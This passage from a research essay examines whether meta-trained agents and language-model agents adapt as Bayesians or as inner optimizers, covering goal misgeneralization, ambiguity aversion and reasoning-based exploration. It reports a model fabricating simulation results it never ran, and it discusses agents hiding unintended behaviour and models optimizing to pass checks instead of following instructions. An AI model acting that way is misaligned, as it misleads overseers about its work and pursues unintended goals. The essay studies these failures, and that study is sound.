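With only three constants fitted to checkpoints from 11 training runs, the model predicted the outputs of regression transformers with an average *R*² of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit. It also did well on a task similar to the coin task, in which a transformer predicted the colors of balls drawn from an urn. On the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues found that even networks trained on many urns drifted slowly toward memorizing. This conflicts with the claim by Raventós and colleagues that above the threshold a network only gets closer to the general solution. The threshold may partly reflect how long researchers train their networks. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the shift to memorizing might never happen if there are so many tasks that the two estimators make nearly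 the same predictions.

Wurgaft and colleagues' model also suggests why Genewein's networks kept the prior they trained on while Raventós's didn't. Genewein's program generated endless new sequences by a compact rule, so there was no long list to memorize, and the simple solution was also the optimal one. By the same reasoning, the network in the coin example should learn the two-coin prior, because a list of two coins is short. But they fitted their model only to sequences from the training tasks, so its success is not direct evidence about new tasks.

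### Learning from unfamiliar images

A new regression task still has the same form as the old ones. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, tested a larger change. They made thousands of tasks from one set of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels with a random linear transformation and shuffling the labels. A transformer received a sequence of images with their labels and had to classify the next image. Its weights stayed fixed during the test, so it could learn a new labeling only from the sequence.

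With few training tasks, the transformer memorized them and classified the first image in a sequence as accurately as the last. With more tasks, it improved within a sequence, but only on tasks it had trained on, which suggests that it was identifying which of those tasks it had been given. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it also improved on new scramblings and on pictures of clothing, which were not in its training data.

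After seeing 99 labeled pictures of clothing, the transformer trained on digits classified the next one correctly 62% of the time. Ordinary gradient descent, learning from the same pictures one at a time, reached 51%. On small color photographs of animals and vehicles, the transformer's accuracy was 19%, compared with 10% for guessing. The transformer's learning procedure was therefore fairly general, but 99 examples weren't enough for a hard problem.

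An LSTM did much worse, scoring 28% on the clothing and 25% on new scramblings of the digits. Kirsch and colleagues found that the amount of information a network can carry forward predicted its success better than the number of weights did. That favors transformers over networks with a hidden state of fixed size, such as Wang's and Duan's agents, which are therefore less likely to become general learners.

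The shift from stored answers to learning at run time is consistent with the 2019 diversity model, in which a greater variety of tasks favors more work by the trained network. These networks learned something more general than a list of tasks, but the extra work is fitting labels or numbers to examples. The experiments give no evidence that a network compares actions using an objective of its own.

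### Reward-trained agents on shifted tasks

An agent has to act to get its evidence, whereas a predictor receives the right answer after every guess. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) tested RL² and VariBAD agents on tasks outside their training range. In the simplest test, the agent starts at the center of a circle and must find a goal on the edge. The goal was always in one quarter of the circle during training and in a different quarter during the test. Other tests changed how fast a simulated cheetah had to run, or replaced the cheetah with an ant-like robot.

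The researchers scored adaptation on a scale where 0 means no better than an untrained network and 1 means as good as an agent trained from scratch on the new task. They tested each agent with fixed weights, and again while gradient descent continued to update them. The table gives the averages.

| Test | RL², fixed weights | RL², updated weights | VariBAD, fixed weights | VariBAD, updated weights |
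|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in a new quarter | −0.49 | 0.52 | −0.20 | 0.91 |
| Same, with reward only near the goal | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Cheetah, new speeds | 0.00 | 0.78 | −0.05 | 0.99 |
| Cheetah, from set speeds to running as far as possible | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| From cheetah to ant, or the reverse | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.66 |

With fixed weights, the agents mostly did no better than an untrained network, and in the first test they did worse. The same agents improved greatly when training resumed. The comparison was uneven, since updating the weights took up to ten million steps of extra experience, but the results show that the procedure in the hidden state could not adapt to these tasks as well as the outer algorithm.

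In the first test, the reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal. If an agent trained only with goals on the left is tested with a goal on the right, its first steps to the left take it farther from the goal, which never happened in training. A general learner would turn around. A Bayesian with the training prior gives this observation zero probability, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what it should believe next, whereas for the fair coin the rule gave a definite but bad forecast.

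In the version with reward only near the goal, Xiong and colleagues examined the path of a VariBAD agent trained on goals to the left. When the goal was on the right, the agent took a fixed route to the left and didn't explore elsewhere. One would expect this from a policy of stored responses that has none for the case where every familiar goal is missing. The result counts against these agents containing a general-purpose optimizer that searches for reward wherever it might be. It doesn't rule out a planner with a narrow model, which would have no basis for going right if its model contained only goals on the left.

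*Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (2020) gives a general reason for such failures. When the whole adaptation procedure is learned, it is no more guaranteed to work on unfamiliar inputs than any other learned model. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, write that meta-trained policies often work only on the exact task distribution they were trained on. To address this, they train a population of policies for different amounts of shift and choose among them when the new tasks arrive.

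The narrow training matters here, because all of Xiong's navigation agents were trained on goals in only a quarter of the circle, whereas Kirsch's transformers began to generalize after thousands of varied tasks. Kuo's predictive agents also did better than plain RL² on altered tasks. We therefore can't conclude that meta-trained agents are always limited to recognizing familiar tasks.

### An agent that followed the wrong partner

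An agent that breaks down on an unfamiliar task usually does little. In the theory of mesa-optimization, the more worrying case is an agent that stays competent but works toward the wrong result. A Bayes-adaptive policy maximizes expected reward under its training prior, but many other goals may lead to the same actions on every training task. The theorem doesn't determine which goal the agent will appear to pursue on other tasks.

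Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe such a case in a meta-trained agent. The Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained the agent to visit colored spheres in the correct order in a simulated three-dimensional world. The order changes each episode, and the agent isn't told what it is. The agent gains 1 point for entering the correct next sphere and loses 1 for entering a wrong one. Any order also works in reverse, so a random guess at the order of five spheres has a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

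During training, the agent often had a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order and disappeared from time to time. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and continue alone. Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following it despite repeatedly losing points, and scored far lower than an agent that acted at random.

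The agent did receive the information it needed. Its observations included its past reward, as in Wang's and Duan's agents, and it had an LSTM memory to track the losses. The training reward was also correct, since the agent earned points only for its own visits to the spheres and none for following. However, a separate training signal encouraged the network to represent the partner's position, which may have made following easier to learn.

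The same kind of agent can learn to use reward as evidence about the order. In a simpler training run, with four spheres in a small, flat world, the Cultural General Intelligence Team saw an agent learn to follow its partner, then to remember the order, and finally to find the order by itself through trial and error. When the team made the worlds larger as the agent improved, it didn't learn to find the order by itself. Experimenting is harder in a large world, and following the partner still worked.

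### Wrong prior or wrong objective

One explanation is that the agent has the wrong prior. In every training episode the partner was right, so a Bayesian agent with the training prior assigns zero probability to a misleading partner. If such an agent loses a point while following the partner, it attributes the loss to its own mistake, such as brushing against the wrong sphere, and keeps following.

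What an agent infers from its losses depends heavily on its prior, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an agent loses a point on 5% of its visits when following a reliable partner, because of slips, and on 90% when following a misleading one. Each loss then multiplies the odds that the partner is misleading by 18. An agent that started with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that its partner was misleading would reach about 85% after three losses in a row, while one that started at zero would stay at zero however many points it lost.

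The Cultural General Intelligence Team suggests that training can make such an agent behave approximately Bayes-optimally. Shah and colleagues describe the same agent as having an unintended goal. These descriptions are compatible because the first is about tasks like those in training, while the second is about a task with a partner that training never included.

The alternative explanation is that the agent has the wrong objective and follows the partner for its own sake. To some extent, no behavioral test can separate the two explanations. A Bayes-optimal agent ranks its possible policies π by

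Σ *P*(θ) *V*(π, θ)

where the sum runs over all tasks θ and *V*(π, θ) is the expected total reward of policy π in task θ. Only the product of the two terms matters. Suppose that one agent gives a misleading partner a probability of 1% and counts all rewards equally. A second gives it a probability of 50%, but values rewards in episodes with a misleading partner at 1/99 of the usual amount. The two agents rank every policy the same way. Since a policy specifies a response to every possible history, watching them for longer or testing them in new situations wouldn't help.

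The argument covers only objectives that value the usual reward differently from task to task. An objective of staying close to a partner is easier to test for. The Cultural General Intelligence Team had a partner demonstrate a wrong order and then disappear. In the episode the team shows, the agent continued with the wrong order alone, which an objective of staying close to the partner doesn't explain. The agent may have falsely believed that the order was correct. It may also have had the goal of imitating the demonstration, which is the goal Shah and colleagues attribute to it.

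In another episode, the partner showed the correct order for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one. The agent followed it into the wrong order, although by then it had seen enough to continue correctly without the partner. This looks more like a wrong objective, because the agent had apparently stored the right answer. But in training, the partner had always been right and the order had never changed during an episode. After the switch, at least one of these assumptions had to be false, and the training prior doesn't determine which. An agent that gave up the second would believe that the order had changed.

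A third possibility is that the agent has neither a detailed belief nor an objective, and uses a stored rule such as "go where the partner goes, or repeat its last route if it is gone." Shah and colleagues' definition of a goal allows this. Under it, a system's behavior is consistent with a goal in some setting if the system performs the corresponding task well there, even if it doesn't represent the goal internally. They also state that goal misgeneralization can occur without search. In the terms of the 2019 paper, the case therefore shows an unintended behavioral objective but not a mesa-objective.

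To distinguish between the explanations, researchers would have to look inside the network. If its hidden state represented the partner's order as the one that earns points, the mistake would come from its belief. If it represented the order as one that loses points and the agent followed it anyway, the prior could not be the whole explanation. The Cultural General Intelligence Team found individual neurons with clear roles. Some indicated whether the partner was present, and another was active while the agent was inside a sphere, whether or not the visit earned a point. Neither finding shows what reward the network expected from the route ahead.

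A wrong belief is a less natural explanation for what happens in Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, where the agent can see the whole board. The agent collects apples for points, loses points when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields for protection. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was usually sensible. In a test of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples.

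This agent could see that the monsters were gone, but it might still have predicted that more would come, since it had little experience of a board without them. A stored habit of collecting shields is at least as plausible an explanation. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included boards without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on episodes of 200.

More varied training would help whether the fault lay in the prior, the objective or a stored rule, so its success wouldn't reveal the cause either. The cause matters more in a capable system. A system with a false belief may change course given evidence it can use. Shah and colleagues expect the worst failures from systems that recognize that their actions aren't what people intended but continue anyway and hide it, which would mean the belief is accurate and the objective is wrong.

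### Training agents to respond to their own ignorance

A different remedy is to train agents to recognize when they don't know enough. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) start by observing that a Bayes-optimal agent uses a prior to assign probabilities to what it doesn't know, then acts just as it would if those probabilities were known.

They illustrate this with two transparent boxes of ten marbles each. The player picks a box, draws a marble at random and receives a payoff that depends on its color. The left box has a known average payoff of zero. All the marbles in the right box are blue, and the player doesn't know what blue pays. A Bayesian who considers −1, 0 and 1 equally likely expects an average of zero from the right box too, and so has no preference between the boxes. Many people would choose the left one because they know what to expect. Economists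 call uncertainty risk when the probabilities are known, as in roulette, and ambiguity when they are unknown.

One way to model a dislike of ambiguity is to give the agent several priors instead of one. It values each action *a* by the worst of the expected rewards that these priors imply:

*Q*(*a*) = min over *p* in Δ of E[reward | *a*, *p*]

Here Δ is the set of priors. The priors nearly agree in familiar situations, so taking the worst case makes little difference. They may disagree widely in unfamiliar situations, so the agent prefers actions whose results are better known. Another approach is to switch to a default behavior, such as stopping, when the disagreement is large.

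Grau-Moya and colleagues change the agent's training so that it meets unfamiliar situations together with the outputs of an ensemble, a group of separately trained models. These models tend to disagree about anything new, and the agent learns from experience what to do when they disagree, so neither response is programmed in. In simple decision experiments, agents trained this way became sensitive to ambiguity. They are no longer Bayes-optimal in the usual sense, but their response to ignorance is still learned in training and stored in the weights, and it requires no search.

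Disagreement among separately trained networks can reveal that a history is unfamiliar, but not that a familiar-looking history comes from an unfamiliar task. In the coin example, several networks trained well on the 20% and 80% coins would all forecast heads with a probability of about 0.68 after seeing one more head than tails, even if the coin were fair, because training determines that answer. They would be more likely to differ after 100 tosses with 50 heads, a history that training almost never produces.

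Shah and colleagues also list ensembles among the possible remedies for goal misgeneralization. The system would keep several models that all did well in training and request human input when they disagreed. Shah and colleagues warn that it might request input too often if it required all the models to agree. But if every model in an ensemble for the sphere-visiting agent had learned to follow the partner, they would all agree on following the anti-expert, and the system would not request input.

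## Whether the Bayesian reading extends to language-model agents

The bandit players and the sphere-visiting agent each started from random weights and learned a single family of tasks. A language-model agent starts from a network already trained to predict an enormous amount of text. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning to solve problems, play games or use websites, and it acts by writing. Its weights usually stay fixed when it is given a new task, as they did in Wang's and Duan's agents, so the same question arises about how it adapts.

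### What changes with a language model

In the bandit experiments, researchers knew the prior because they wrote the program that drew the machines. A language model gets its prior from text, and nobody can write that prior down. Reinforcement learning then changes the model further. As a result, nobody can generally calculate the Bayes-optimal behavior. Researchers can only build special tasks in which they supply all the probabilities, or check whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. *Position* (2026) cites Mikulik's and Ortega's results as examples of Bayesian updating inside a network, but describes the choice of how to represent uncertainty in language-model systems as partly unsettled.

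A language model's memory is also different, because it reads its past from the context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once. As long as everything fits, the window holds each observation word for word, like the list of tosses that one coin predictor kept. The window is then a sufficient statistic regardless of what the model does with it, so finding the relevant information there doesn't show whether the model has formed beliefs.

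The most important change is that the model can write out its reasoning. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) in each forward pass through its layers, then reads that token back as input. Millidge's distinction between an optimizer within one forward pass and one that forms across several is therefore relevant. Millidge thinks that getting a model to reason step by step already elicits a very basic form of direct optimization.

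In the two-pull game, for example, a model could write that trying the unknown arm first is worth about 1.108, that starting with the known arm is worth 1.10, and that it will therefore try the unknown arm. No single pass has to compare the two plans, but over the whole text the model proposes two candidates, scores them and picks one. Someone who examined one pass at a time, as Jenner's group did with the chess network, could miss this search. A model that can run code can also write a short program that works through all 8,855 situations of the 20-pull game, so that the search happens outside the network.

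### Reasoning as exploration

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, apply the Bayes-adaptive framework to math problems. Their starting point is that under ordinary reinforcement learning, a model can earn full reward on its training problems by memorizing the answers. When they limited a model to 32 tokens per response, it learned to skip the reasoning and give only the answer. It matched the training accuracy of a model allowed 1,024 tokens, but did poorly on new problems.

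They argue that a model should instead keep considering several possible answers. In their example, an agent explores a branching tree with four equally likely end points, one of which is correct. A policy that can't respond to feedback succeeds a quarter of the time, while one that rules out each failed end point and backtracks always succeeds. This advantage grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. But the example assumes that the agent receives a reward signal at each end point. A model working on a math problem gets no such signal until it submits its answer, so it has to learn to judge its own attempts.

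The training algorithm works as follows:

1. The model writes five solutions to a problem. Their final answers, together with the correct one, are the hypotheses.
2. After every 128 tokens of reasoning, the algorithm reads off the probability that the model would give each answer if it had to stop there.
3. The algorithm multiplies this probability by exp(−|*r* − *r*ᵢ|) for every earlier step. Here *r* is the amount by which the step changed the probability of the correct answer, and *r*ᵢ is the amount by which it changed the probability of answer *i*. After rescaling, the products serve as a posterior over the hypotheses.
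4. The algorithm values each step by its average worth under this posterior and adjusts the model to favor steps with high values.

Suppose a step raises the probability of a wrong answer from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers that of the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.2. Then *r* is −0.1 and *r*ᵢ is 0.4, so the wrong answer's weight is multiplied by exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. Its odds relative to the correct answer fall from 3:1 to about 1.8:1.

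The training algorithm does this bookkeeping and has access to the correct answer. After training, the model only generates text, so the method's success can't show that the model itself holds a posterior. The gains in accuracy were also small. On four math benchmarks, the three models that Zhang and colleagues trained averaged 60.3%, 65.1% and 59.3%, against 58.4%, 63.5% and 58.9% with GRPO, a common method that here rewarded only the final answer. The reductions in length were larger, with up to 50% fewer tokens than GRPO in tests on the smallest model. Before training, that model wrote phrases such as "let's reconsider" more often but solved fewer problems, so such phrases are poor evidence of useful exploration.

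A toy task in the same study shows how easily a stored response can be mistaken for adaptation. An agent has to produce a particular digit three times in a row within 29 steps. The digit is 0 or 1 in training and 2 in the test. The agent with Bayesian training succeeded on the new digit, while the agent with ordinary reinforcement learning memorized the old ones. But 29 steps are exactly enough to include every possible triplet of the digits 0, 1 and 2, so a fixed sequence would also succeed every time, without any belief about which digit is correct.

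Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, likewise treat each math problem as a task to adapt to. They divide the reasoning into "episodes" at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and measure progress by making the model stop and answer after an episode. If the answer is now more likely to be right, they give the episode a bonus. Training with this bonus raised one small model's average accuracy from 44.9% to 47.1%, compared with 46.0% when only the final answer was rewarded.

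They also examined a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On hard problems where it wrote 41 to 45 episodes, the later ones often failed to improve its accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Stopping early and taking a majority vote among several quick answers worked better for the same amount of computation. A model that writes out many alternatives is therefore not necessarily searching effectively.

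Math problems also fit the Bayesian account less well than bandits do, because no new evidence arrives while the model reasons. An ideal Bayesian with unlimited computation would know the answer as soon as it read the question. The model's uncertainty comes from limited computation, which the theorem about meta-trained predictors doesn't cover. When accuracy improves with more reasoning, the model must be working something out at run time, as the Sokoban network did when it had extra steps before its first move.

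### Learning from one attempt to the next

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) stay closer to Duan's original scheme in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. They gave Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, the model wrote a reflection on what went wrong, which it could read during the next attempt. Training gave earlier attempts credit for later success, discounted by 40% for each attempt in between. The table compares the percentage of tasks this model solved with the percentage solved using the best ordinary method, which trained on the same number of attempts but treated each one separately.

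| Task | Ordinary RL, first attempt | Ordinary RL, within three | Meta-RL, first attempt | Meta-RL, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Online shopping | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

On Minesweeper and shopping, the meta-trained model does worse at first and better later, as expected of a policy that gives up some immediate reward for information. That explanation doesn't fit Sokoban, where the whole board is visible. Later attempts there probably succeed because the model corrects its plan.

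An experiment on the agent's memory is evidence against reading the agent as an ideal Bayesian. The model solved 80.5% of Minesweeper boards when it had only its reflections, 69.5% when it had only the record of its earlier moves, and 74.4% when it had both. Extra information can't make an ideal Bayesian do worse on average, since it can always ignore what it doesn't need. The reflection seems to partly serve the same purpose as the four counts do for a bandit player, but it also contains a plan.

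Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, tested whether the ability to improve across attempts transfers to other games. They trained models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and blackjack, then tested them on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. By the third attempt, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 55% of the mazes and 59% of the codes. The same model solved 22% and 27% before training, and 45% and 21% when trained on single attempts instead. A 14-billion-parameter version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on average. The trained model also began to summarize its past failures without being told to.

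These agents adapted to new kinds of game, whereas Xiong's navigation agents couldn't even find a goal in an unfamiliar quarter of a circle. But although the games were new to the reinforcement learning, the text that the models had learned from almost certainly discussed mazes and Mastermind, so they may have been doing what Demski calls task location. The evidence for better exploration is also weaker than the success rates suggest. After a failed first attempt at a maze, the model visited 4.69 new positions on average, up from 1.64 before training, but training on single attempts was enough to raise the figure to 4.11.

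In Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, the hidden fact is how an opponent plays. The agent meets the same opponent three times, and training rewards each game's improvement on the one before. Without discounting, the improvements add up to the score in the last game:

*R*₁ + (*R*₂ − *R*₁) + (*R*₃ − *R*₂) = *R*₃

The agent can then use the first two games to probe the opponent. In the final game of tic-tac-toe, it succeeded 67.2% of the time, compared with 60.2% for Jiang's method and 41.4% for the best ordinary method. Yang and colleagues use the term "inner optimization loop" for the series of games in their training set-up. They measured how often the agent succeeded, but did not examine what the model computes between games.

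*ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) rewards information directly. Its agent must identify a secret number by asking about its properties, and each question earns a reward for the share of remaining candidates that it rules out. After this training, a model with only 1.5 billion weights found the number in 45.3% of games. Training on the total reward for the game instead gave 14.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 43.1% without special training. The Bellman equation for a Bayes-adaptive agent has no such bonus for information. The difference hardly matters when the only goal is to find the number, but in a task with many useless facts to discover, an agent trained this way might pursue them anyway.

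### Tests of Bayesian updating

Researchers usually test whether language models update like Bayesians by asking for probabilities in words or reading them from the model's output. *BASIL* (2025) specifies that "belief" in its experiments means these stated estimates, not anything inside the network. By contrast, Mikulik's and Kuo's groups probed hidden states.

Early results were mixed. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran et al., 2025) found that, before any further training, larger and more capable models updated more coherently. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a case in which new evidence overrode a model's prior. The model assigned a hypothesis a probability of 0.51, although combining its prior with the evidence gave 0.74. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models could update in a roughly Bayesian way, but that their updates got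 worse as interactions went on.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) show how much depends on written reasoning. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein, using made-up names so that the models couldn't recall the answers. A model receives the prior, the exact rules that link each class to the results of six possible experiments, and the results so far. It must then state the probability of each class.

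Without reasoning, all five models tested strayed far from the correct posterior. When the models also chose the experiments, their final probability on the true class was at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program's. With reasoning on, the three models that had this option came close to the exact posterior, and the best matched the program throughout. In a harder version where no formula gives the answer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it needed a simulation, then reported the results of one it had never run. Once it could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

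Mikulik's networks update in the hidden state, in a single step shaped by training, whereas these language models do much of the updating in the text they generate. The language models have learned how to apply Bayes' rule and work through each case separately, so the belief itself is not amortized. This is run-time computation but not search, because applying a formula doesn't involve choosing among candidates. The result doesn't count against the theorem, because nobody had trained the models on these protein worlds. A network trained on millions of them might well learn to answer in one pass.

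Filbry and colleagues also checked whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Someone who assigns probabilities of 60% and 50% to two mutually exclusive outcomes will accept a pair of bets that is certain to lose money. When the researchers asked about related events in separate conversations, they found contradictions like this in more than half of the cases for almost every model and rule. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one case in 30 for Google's smaller Gemma model. The models' answers therefore don't seem to come from one stable set of stored beliefs, and much of the consistency within a conversation comes from having the earlier answers in context.

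A more permissive Bayesian reading avoids the question of mechanism. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) treats the history of a repeated game as data and the model's predictions about its opponent as a posterior predictive. On this "as if Bayesian" view, the model must not give zero probability to anything the opponent might do. The sphere-visiting agent failed when its partner started to mislead it, perhaps because it had given that behavior zero probability.

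Programmers can also build the belief into the agent's design. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes an agent that does posterior sampling with a belief kept as written text. The agent uses one prompt to draw a plausible description of the task from the belief, another to choose actions that suit the description, and a third to revise the belief afterwards. The belief is easy to find, but the method shares the weakness of posterior sampling on VariBAD's grid, where the agent never chose an action in order to learn from it.

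### Exploration and ARC-AGI-3

Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models explore in-context?*, found that the language models of the time rarely explored reliably in bandit problems. According to *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a 2025 comparison with people found that models with reasoning behaved more like humans on simple bandit problems. In more complex settings, those models still had trouble with directed exploration, which means trying an option because of what it might reveal.

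At least one newer model does much better on ARC-AGI-3, a demanding test of adaptation made up of unfamiliar interactive games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, in a run that ARC Prize verified and that used a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

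Scores this high are evidence against the claim that language-model agents can only handle tasks whose rules they have been told. They are much weaker evidence about how the model adapts. It might recognize each game as a variant of something familiar, narrow down a belief about the rules, write out several plans and compare them, or combine all three. The gap between the two set-ups also suggests that the score depends partly on the software around the model, which can change what the model remembers and how long it can reason. Both affect whether it can search across passes.

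Researchers could study the mechanism by varying the written reasoning and holding everything else fixed. If a model kept its score when it had to act without writing any reasoning first, stored responses or computation within a single forward pass would be enough to produce that score. If the score collapsed, the model would need the written reasoning, though it could be using it to infer the rules as well as to plan.

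### Whether written deliberation makes the model an inner optimizer

A model that writes down several plans, estimates what each would achieve and carries out the best one seems to meet the 2019 definition of an optimizer. Its objective may even be stated in the context. Its written reasoning can also show the candidate plans and their scores, whereas researchers had to work out the competition between routes in the Sokoban network from its weights.

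The search counts as internal even though the text leaves the network between passes, because the agent that acts is the model together with its context, just as a recurrent agent includes its hidden state. A more serious problem is that the written comparison may not decide the action. Nath and colleagues cite warnings from other research that visible reasoning isn't necessarily faithful evidence of how well a model reasons. The text clearly affects performance, since Filbry's models were far less accurate without it and Jiang's agents could improve when their reflections were all they remembered. A direct test would be to change one number in a written comparison, such as 1.108 to 1.08 in the two-pull game, and see whether the model then takes the other arm.

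The argument against calling such a model a mesa-optimizer is that, although it searches, the prompt supplies its goal each time. A model that compares two arms in order to win can make the same comparison in order to lose if the user asks it to. The theory of mesa-optimization is about an objective that training has built into the network, which persists across situations and may differ from what the programmers wanted. On this argument, the model has a general skill at searching but no fixed objective. It has learned from text and reward what useful deliberation looks like, and it produces the kind that suits the prompt.

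That argument is most convincing for a model trained only on text, because text shows people pursuing many different goals. Reinforcement learning tasks are less varied in one respect, since the reward usually depends on passing some check at the end. Training could therefore teach the model to judge its plans by whether they would pass the check, whatever the prompt said.

Researchers could look for such a standard with tasks in which following the instructions and passing the check require different plans. If the model kept choosing the plan that passes, it might have a fixed objective, or it might have inferred from its training that the check reflects what the user actually wants. The same ambiguity between a wrong objective and a wrong prior arose with the sphere-visiting agent. A language model can at least state a reason for its choice, but researchers would still have to establish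 whether that reason determined it.
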